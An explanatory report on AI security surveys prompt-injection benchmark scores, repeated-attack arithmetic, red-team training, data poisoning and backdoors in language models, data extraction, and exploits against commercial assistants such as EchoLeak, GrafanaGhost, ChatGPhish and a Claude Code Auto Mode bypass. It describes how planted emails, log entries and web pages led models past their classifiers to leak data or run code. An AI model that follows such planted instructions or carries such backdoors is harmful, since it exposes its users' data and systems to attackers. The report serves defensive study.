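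In August 2026, OpenAI reported how well its GPT-5.6 models withstood GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, 3.77% succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to strengthen these models. One technique worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol.

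In November 2026, the American company Reflection released an open-weight model called Beam. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives attack success rates of 3.1% and 3.6% on two sets of agent tasks. Both tests used one fixed message, planted in a tool's output and written as if it came from the user, telling the agent to do something else first. Reflection states that the two rates do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

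None of these percentages can be set beside the others, even when they describe the same model.

| Model | Result in one test | Result in another test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of all attempts in the 2026 competition | 4.7% for a single "very strong" attack in a Gray Swan benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% on average in OpenAI's indirect tests | 33.3% in a test by the security company PromptArmor |
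| Beam | 3.1% against one fixed message, in Reflection's test | 72.9% in PromptArmor's test |

The second figure for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor, which sells protection against prompt injection, adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It models the attacks on ones its researchers have discovered and aims for attacks that still work on the strongest models. Reflection used a template that other researchers had published with an older benchmark.

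The order of the models can change from one test to another. In OpenAI's indirect prompt injection tests, Luna had the lowest attack success rate of the three GPT-5.6 models and Sol the highest. In the Gray Swan results that Schneier quotes, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%.

A company considering a model may find no published results from prompt injection tests on it. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent use, with results for repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for one kind, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

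A model can also have a low attack success rate because it often fails to carry out instructions of any kind, so the rate means little without the share of ordinary tasks the model completes. In Reflection's tests, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the planted message only 1.2% of the time on the first set of tasks, a lower rate than Beam's. But when nobody was attacking it, it completed just 61% of those tasks and 22% of the second set.

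### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one failure says nothing about the next attempt, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

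P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Schneier quotes a 3.1% success rate for one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. Each attempt therefore fails with probability 0.969, and 0.969 to the power of 15 is about 0.62. The formula gives an attacker with 15 attempts about a 38% chance of success, but Gray Swan measured 20.0%. Other models show a similar gap. The last two rows below come from the older benchmark that The Decoder describes.

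| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rates are lower because attempts tend to fail together. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose there are 100 scenarios for Sol, and each attempt has a 14% chance of success in 22 of them and no chance in the other 78. A single attempt would then succeed about 3.1% of the time on average, which matches the measured rate. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have broken about 90% of the 22 weak scenarios, or roughly 20 of the 100, which is also close to the measured figure.

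These numbers are invented to fit, but the effect is general. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, the average success rate over several attempts is lower than the formula predicts from the average single-attempt rate, because extra attempts add nothing in scenarios that are already broken or cannot be broken.

The attempts may also resemble each other. If 15 attacks are variations on one trick that the model has learned to ignore, they will probably all fail. Gray Swan's two figures for Sol could reflect similar attempts, unequal scenarios, or both.

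If every attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed against Sol about 96% of the time in any scenario. In the invented example, the same attacker would succeed in the 22 weak scenarios and always fail in the rest. The shop would then need to know whether its ticket assistant resembles a weak scenario or a strong one, which it can't learn from the average. The US standards agency NIST likewise suggests looking at results for particular tasks as well as the overall rate.

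Repeated attempts can also work better than the formula predicts, because it assumes that p stays the same, while an attacker who studies each failure may raise p with every attempt. In the benchmark built from the 2025 challenge, the attack success rate for most models came close to 100% within ten attacks, including models for which a single attack worked on only a fraction of the behaviours. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, the formula would give 89% after ten attempts.

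The two forms of the success rate differed widely in Gray Swan's tests of Beam. Its automated attacker, Shade, had up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Reflection reports that individual injection attempts rarely worked, but that a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. When an attack is very easy to repeat, such as by sending the shop another ticket, the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds is the more useful figure. Reflection adds that comparisons with other models need caution because Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models.

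### From a test score to the risk in a company

An attack success rate measures the share of attacks that work, but a company's losses also depend on how many attacks it receives. An assistant with a 0.2% rate that receives thousands of attacks may cause greater losses than one with a 20% rate that is never attacked. The competitions cannot be used to estimate how common attacks are, because their organisers paid people to attack. That estimate requires records from real deployments.

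The software around the model also changes the result. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without extra safeguards, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Anthropic then added checks on the content the model reads and a separate program that reviews risky actions before they happen. With these safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports. A company that connects the same model to its own browser tool without these safeguards cannot rely on this result.

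Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly produce the observed zero successes. Attackers can also use methods that nobody tried in the test, and researchers have broken a commercial product that had scored 0.00%.

Reflection reduced attack success rates for several models by adding a short policy to the developer's instructions, telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the rate on the first set of tasks fell from 32.5% to 5.2%. The policy is worth having because it is easy to add and did little harm to ordinary work. But Reflection tested it only against the same fixed message, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which also work through the prompt, looked just as good before Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks.

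The rest of an application can make a successful attack more damaging. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in one of its offices. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. The damage depended on what Vendy was allowed to do with prices and orders, which the attack success rate for a model doesn't measure.

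### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often train a model on the successful attacks that their red-teaming tools find. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested in November 2026 whether training on more of these successes produces a stronger model. It used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train an attacking model by rewarding it for every injection that works.

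The researchers used each tool to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith had a success rate of 68.75% and RL-Hammer 33.39%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports 7,132 working attacks from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

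Under the strongest of the three attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, while the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks failed on 11. The sample is small, and the researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the tool with more successes produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so the attacking model can satisfy them by rephrasing a sentence or inserting irrelevant text. A model trained on these attacks may learn to resist thousands of versions of one trick but remain vulnerable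 to others. The problem may be widespread, since *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most earlier automated tools for prompt injection aim for a high success rate without also aiming for varied techniques.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking model an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it has not found before. It also trains the defending model to ignore planted instructions without abandoning the user's task. In one standard test, ready-made attacks on the hardened models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks.

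A CISO who hears that a supplier tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks should ask how many different techniques those attacks used, and whether the testers adapted any of the attacks to the supplier's own defence.

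## Experiments on poisoned data, leaked data and copied models

Data poisoning starts in the data that a model learns from or searches, earlier than prompt injection, which works on a model that is already running. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web (pretraining). They or their customers may then train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job (fine-tuning). A model can also search data without being changed by it (retrieval).

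Very few companies pretrain a model. The kitchen shop might fine-tune one on its old support chats or connect a rented model to its help pages. That choice determines which of the following attacks could affect it. Some plant data, while others take data or the model itself.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Which company is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning pretraining data | Text on web pages that a model developer collects | One that pretrains, and everyone who later uses its model |
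| Poisoning fine-tuning data | A way to add examples, for instance as a contractor or data supplier | One that fine-tunes |
| Poisoning a retrieval store | The ability to add or edit a document | One that retrieves |
| Extracting memorised text | Access to the model, and often the words that come before the secret | One that trains or fine-tunes on confidential data |
| Recovering text from embeddings | A copy of the stored embeddings | One that retrieves |
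| Probing a shared index | An account with the same supplier | One that retrieves through a shared service |
| Copying a model | An account and a budget for queries | One that offers outsiders a model it has trained or fine-tuned |

### 250 documents in the pretraining data

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the percentage of training data an attacker controls, but for a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

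The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how random its continuations were.

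The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model wrote after the trigger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant more harmful backdoors, such as ones that bypass safety rules. The experiment leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, and whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

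Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested a harmful behaviour and followed it through later training. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update, that a certain trigger calls for downloading and running a script from the attacker's server.

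The backdoor survived, and with 0.1% of the data poisoned, about half a million documents, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. The trigger was a file path containing Anthropic's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker had to place in something the agent would read, the figure was 10.5%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, it fell to 1.4% in a single training run. The gibberish experiment used 250 documents, a tenth as many, so that number should not be applied to harmful actions.

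In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models were more vulnerable, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. A company that rents a model cannot inspect its pretraining data, and normal performance checks would not reveal a backdoor like this. Containment still helps because the surrounding software can block the agent's command before it does any damage.

### Clean examples that strengthen the poison

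Fewer people can write to a company's fine-tuning data, but they may include outside contractors, or customers if the company trains on their chats. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

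*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse produced a backdoor with a success rate above 90%. Later training on clean examples of preferred and rejected answers deactivated the backdoor.

Adding clean data to a poisoned dataset can also make the poison take effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the small model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

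Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists. Training could link the German to either, and it favours the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The researchers express this in a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the planted trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a sets how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c sets how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching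 clean lists raises L to 76%. The formula is incomplete, since another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit without clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists.

A company could therefore test a supplier's dataset by fine-tuning on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing in its own clean examples. The clean data has to resemble the poison. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the models produced no German. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, on poison they had built themselves, so the danger to a typical company is uncertain. But testing the model again after training on the final mixture takes little effort.

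### One planted document

Poisoning a retrieval store requires no model training, and anyone who can post a review at the shop might be able to do it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack and identified two conditions for success. The search must retrieve the planted text for the target question, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer.

These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, so the researchers joined two pieces of text, one for each condition. At the shop, a review could begin "How long is the guarantee on this kettle?" and continue with a false statement that it lasts ten years. The attacker does not need to read the stored texts or query the model. With five planted texts per question among 2.7 million genuine ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of target questions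 in one dataset.

That test favoured the attacker, because the system retrieved only five passages and the planted texts could fill all five places. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, planted a single document for each of 921 factual questions. It claimed that many outdated sources gave the old answer and that the latest data confirmed a different one. All the systems used the same model, GPT-5-mini. On questions that each system otherwise answered correctly, the attack succeeded:

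- 81.9% of the time against simple retrieval of ten passages;
- 43.8% of the time against an agent that could search again;
- 24.4% of the time against a system that wrote code to compare passages from a much larger set, typically about 2,600.

The last system may have done better simply because genuine passages outnumbered the planted one so heavily.

Korn also planted false passages without the claim about outdated sources or any wording designed to attract the search. These misled simple retrieval 30.7% of the time and the agent 9.4%. An out-of-date policy page at the shop could have a similar effect without an attacker.

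Even Korn's attacker knew the exact question and the correct answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that success rates fell as the knowledge base grew. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) adds that existing attacks cover a limited range of questions and are tested with a different search method from the one used in many large deployments. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how often an attack would succeed at a particular company, but one document is clearly enough in some systems. The shop could keep reviews out of the index its assistant uses for questions about guarantees and refunds.

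### Getting training text back out

Models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker can sometimes get them to repeat it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue it. Two models continued the text immediately, and the other two did so only after the researchers tried many variants of the request with altered spelling and word order.

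Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Most experiments across the eleven copyrighted books tested extracted 10% or less of the book. A famous book probably appears in training data many times, in whole or in quotation, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reveal a customer's phone number that appears only once.

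In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repetition in fine-tuning data affects the extraction of personal details. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on data in which email addresses and phone numbers appeared between 1 and 50 times, then prompted each model with the words that had preceded the address or number. Ten repetitions were enough to extract at least half of these details from two models. Extracting half took 50 repetitions in a third model. In the fourth, which its maker had pretrained with privacy protection, the share extracted stayed below half at every repetition count.

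A regular customer's address could easily appear ten times in the shop's support tickets. The shop could remove duplicates before training, or use differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from the four models trained this way, though the models became less useful to varying degrees. One of the training tasks taught the models to output personal details, which may have made extraction easier than it would be elsewhere.

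Fine-tuning can also leak data between colleagues. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) points out that a model trained on several departments' files can reveal them to any employee who uses it, regardless of access rights. With retrieval, the software can check permissions before it adds a document to the context window, but it can't do this for text the model has memorised.

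A company that lets customers fine-tune its model gives them another way to extract its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training data.

### Leaks from search indexes and shared servers

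As Natanzi and Tang note, a defence against memorisation does not protect a retrieval store with loose permissions. An attacker who has stolen an embedding and can run the same embedding model can guess the text, convert the guess into numbers, compare them with those in the stolen embedding, and revise the guess until the two sets nearly match. The shop should therefore restrict access to its embeddings as strictly as to the documents themselves.

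An attacker may also be able to infer whether a particular text is in a private store, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists as a type of attack. For a law firm, the presence of a draft merger agreement could itself be sensitive.

With a shared index, even the number of results can reveal such information. Suppose the shop's supplier fetches the ten closest passages from all its retailers, then removes those that don't belong to the retailer asking. If a rival asks about a kettle recall and receives only six passages, it can infer that other retailers hold four documents on the subject. Searching a separate index for each retailer prevents this.

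The servers that run a model can leak in a similar way. To save computing, they may store the results of processing the beginning of one customer's prompt and reuse them for another prompt that begins identically, which makes the second response arrive faster. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that use this timing to infer other customers' prompts. A company that only rents a model is exposed and depends on the provider to keep customers' stored results separate.

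### What a copied model contains

A rival could send the shop's assistant tens of thousands of questions about kitchen appliances, save the answers and fine-tune an open-weight model on them. The fine-tuned model would answer similar questions in a similar way, but the rival would not have the original model's parameters, its training data or the shop's order database. The copy might also do badly on questions unlike the ones the rival asked.

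Zhou and colleagues also list attacks that steal a model's parameters through its public interface. Some interfaces return the probabilities of possible next words along with the text, which gives an attacker more information. But a 2024 demonstration on OpenAI models recovered only one layer, which is far from a working copy.

If the shop rents its model, most of the copied ability belongs to the model's maker. The shop loses whatever expertise its staff put into the answers, and it pays for the computing used by the rival's questions. A company that has fine-tuned a model on years of specialist work has more to lose, because a competitor can train a model on the answers it sells. The company can limit queries and watch for accounts that work systematically through a subject, but a patient rival can spread the questions over many accounts.

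## Attacks that researchers have demonstrated on commercial products

Most of the experiments on poisoning and extraction used systems that the researchers had built for the purpose. Security researchers also attack products that companies already use, and usually tell the vendor before they publish. A successful demonstration shows that an attack works on one product in one configuration, but not how often criminals use it. Because researchers rarely publish their failures, demonstrations also cannot show what share of products is vulnerable.

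### EchoLeak: stealing data with one email

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker could not use Copilot, which is open only to a company's own staff, but could email an employee.

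Suppose the kitchen shop uses Copilot and a fraudster targets its finance manager.

1. The fraudster sends the manager a long email that looks like a collection of staff guides, with the same instructions under every heading.
2. Some days later, the manager asks Copilot about the rules on parental leave. The retrieval step finds part of the email among the closest matches and adds it to the context window, next to the shop's own documents.
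3. The instructions ask for the most sensitive information available, written into the web address of an image. The model's reply includes that image.
4. The manager's browser displays the reply and requests the image automatically. The request carries the data to the fraudster's server.

The email covers many subjects because the fraudster cannot know what the manager will ask. A retrieval system typically cuts a long document into chunks and stores a separate embedding for each one, so an email with many headings has many chances to match a question. Aim's researchers call this "RAG spraying". They also considered a subtler method, garbling copies of the text with random characters. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, this moved a text's embedding farther than the distance between two unrelated subjects. But they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and plain headings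 were enough. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

Text from outside the company led the model to use data from inside it, which Aim calls an "LLM scope violation." This is another confused deputy attack, in which the fraudster exploits the manager's access rights through the model.

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and had built several safeguards into Copilot. EchoLeak passed all of them.

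| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that screens incoming text for prompt injection | The email seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes links to outside websites from replies | The filter did not recognise a less common way of writing links and images |
| A browser rule that loads images only from approved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch an outside address on request |
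| References to the documents behind an answer | The email asked the reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons |

The link filter and the browser rule are both controls on output. Their failure is a case of improper output handling, because the software treated an address in the model's reply as safe to visit.

The researchers needed several attempts to find a complete route for getting data out. Their first version used a link, which the employee had to click. An image removed the need for a click, but the browser rule blocked the request. They got around the rule through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but this worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Using Teams instead removed that condition.

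### What EchoLeak exposed and what Microsoft repaired

EchoLeak could leak anything in Copilot's context window. Ravia lists the chat history, retrieved documents, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. A stolen contract would count as sensitive information disclosure on the OWASP list. Material that the software adds without showing it to the user counts as hidden context exposure, and the attack could in principle also have leaked a system prompt or a list of tools. An outsider could obtain this material without chatting with Copilot.

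Keeping technical details secret gave Copilot little protection. Aim's researchers didn't know which embedding model it used, but they worked around this with a list of headings. A browser has to receive the list of approved image sites to enforce it, so the researchers could read that list and search it for a service that would forward a request. This supports OWASP's advice to design an application as if attackers will discover everything in its context window.

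Microsoft finished repairing Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, and Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers did not have to do anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is the best available account of the repair, but it is second-hand, based on public information rather than a reproduction of the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common type of link from outside content, and that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some situations.

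If that account is right, the main repair blocked only the last step of the attack, sending the data out. The attacker's address would be removed from the email before the model read it, but the model might still follow the other instructions. Willison had observed that vendors usually fix such flaws this way. Reddy and Gujral, who compared defences by reasoning and not by experiment, also favour blocking this step. They expect that labelling outside text would hinder the early steps without preventing the leak, while strict limits on which addresses the software may contact would prevent it.

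Aim's publications disagree about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, notes that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting would have kept the planted text out of the context window, but it would also have stopped Copilot from summarising a customer's message. Both pages promote a product that Aim built to stop such attacks.

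*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Under both ratings, an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. The scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how likely it is. Microsoft reported that it knew of no attacks on customers using the flaw, so EchoLeak was a vulnerability, not an incident, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as a prompt injection that somebody had "weaponized". Microsoft was well placed to look for earlier attacks because Copilot and the Teams service both ran on its servers, but nobody outside the company can repeat that check.

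A related attack called ShadowLeak would have been harder for a victim to notice. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and, if the user allows it, read a Gmail account. Invisible instructions in an email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address containing that data. Because the agent made the visit from the provider's servers rather than the user's browser, a company that monitored all its own computers might have no record of the leak. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

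### GrafanaGhost: a flaw that both sides describe differently

Companies use Grafana to monitor their servers, finances and customer systems, and its AI assistant can read the logs, which are running records of events. In April 2026, the security company Noma published GrafanaGhost, an attack on the assistant. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* reports that the attack starts with a specially written web address. Many servers log every address that visitors request, so an outsider can often add text to a company's logs by requesting a page. The assistant can then read any instructions that the address contains.

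At first, the model identified the planted instructions as an attack and refused to follow them. Noma's researchers experimented until they found a keyword that made it treat the instructions as routine. To get past Grafana's image check, which was supposed to reject outside websites, they wrote the attacker's address in a form that the check treated as an internal path but the browser treated as an external site. The assistant's reply then loaded an "image" from the attacker's server, and the request included company data.

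The data left by almost the same route as in EchoLeak, and the mistake in handling the output was almost the same too. A check on a model's output protects the user only if it parses the output the same way as the program that acts on it. A stricter model would not have fixed the faulty check.

Grafana Labs quickly fixed the image component but rejected Noma's description of the attack. Its CISO, Joe McManus, said that a user would have had to repeatedly tell the assistant to follow the instructions in the logs, even after it had warned about them. Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and produced no visible warning, according to a summary on daily.dev. Grafana also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that data had leaked from its cloud service.

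Noma and Grafana agree that the image check was faulty, and the repair confirms it, but the danger to a company depends on what an employee must do for the attack to work, which they dispute. If Noma is right, an employee could trigger a leak by browsing the logs normally, whereas Grafana's account requires the employee to ignore several warnings. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* quotes Bradley Smith, deputy CISO at the security company BeyondTrust, who thought the findings might be "mostly hype" for well-protected companies and questioned whether the attack would work against standard network controls. In either case, a company could stop the image request by blocking connections to unknown servers.

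### ChatGPhish: an attack on the reader's trust

The security company Permiso published the ChatGPhish attack on 29 May 2026. An employee asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page, and hidden content on the page makes links and images chosen by the attacker appear in the summary. PointGuard AI's *Any Web Page Can Turn ChatGPT Into a Phisher* lists what an attacker could display: fake security alerts, buttons that lead to phishing sites, and QR codes. An employee would probably scan a QR code with a phone, which the company's web filters may not cover.

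ChatGPhish does not need access to files, a mailbox or a payment tool, so removing an assistant's access to private data, which would have stopped EchoLeak, does little against it. The attacker exploits people's trust in what appears in ChatGPT's window. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) explains that ChatGPT itself is not compromised. An employee who has learned to distrust links in emails may not distrust them in an assistant's answer, especially if nothing on the screen distinguishes the summarized page's content from ChatGPT's own wording.

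Even if the employee clicks nothing, loading an image from the attacker's server also gives the attacker the employee's IP address, some browser details, and the time the employee read the summary. That is a much smaller leak than a stolen document, but it could help someone prepare a more targeted attack.

Permiso had reported the problem to OpenAI in late April, and nobody had confirmed a fix by publication. VPNCentral's *ChatGPhish Attack Turns Web Pages Into Phishing Payloads Inside ChatGPT Summaries* notes that the attack worked on an ordinary self-hosted page as well as on the code-sharing site GitHub. It adds that OpenAI has long described prompt injection as a hard problem, similar to the tricks fraudsters play on people. The demonstration proves that the lure can appear, but it would take a study with people to learn whether employees would fall for it more often than for an ordinary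 phishing email.

### A test score of 0.00% and a targeted attack

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. Developers used to have to approve most commands. Auto Mode replaces these approvals with automatic checks. One check scans the content the agent reads for planted instructions, and another, a classifier, blocks actions that look dangerous or do not match what the user wants. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for several paid plans in August 2026.

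Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that human approval had become a weak safeguard, since users approved 97% of requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is large.

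Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Opus 5 also had no failures in the separate test with 129 browser scenarios.

The 0.00% is less informative than it looks, as Anthropic's own description shows. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones. Even without Auto Mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for Auto Mode to stop. Running a scenario ten times is also little evidence about other scenarios. As with the 129 browser scenarios, zero failures do not prove a rate of zero. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, about 4% of all scenarios could be vulnerable.

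The miss rate was higher in another test in the same article, for which the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks specifically to find weaknesses in the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately extreme and that the miss rate in normal use would be different.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, tested whether the 0.00% would hold up against an attack designed for this product. He asked Claude Code to summarise a web page that he had set up to look like a small archive of historical notebooks. The page contained no harmful instructions, but the site made the agent's usual way of reading pages fail, so the agent switched to a more powerful tool and downloaded the archive as a set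 of files.

The notebooks were encoded, and the archive included a program to decode them. Claude sensibly refused to run this unknown program, a response Rehberger had planned for. It wrote its own decoder instead and ran it in the folder with the downloaded files. The decoder used a standard component of the programming language, but the computer loaded a malicious file from the folder in its place, which ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine. In the demonstration, this code opened the calculator, a conventional and harmless way to show that an attacker could have run something else. In another version, it started a second Claude session with its own access to tools.

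The decoder Claude wrote worked correctly, but running it among files from a stranger was dangerous. This was therefore another case of improper output handling, in which the output was program code instead of an image address.

Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each. Crosley reports three, three and four successes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, which gives the reported range of 60% to 80%. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, since three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. For a company, though, the exact rate matters less than whether the attack worked repeatedly, which it did. His results do not contradict the 0.00% figure, because the 72 scenarios did not include his attack. Like Nasr and colleagues, Rehberger adapted his attack to the defence he was testing.

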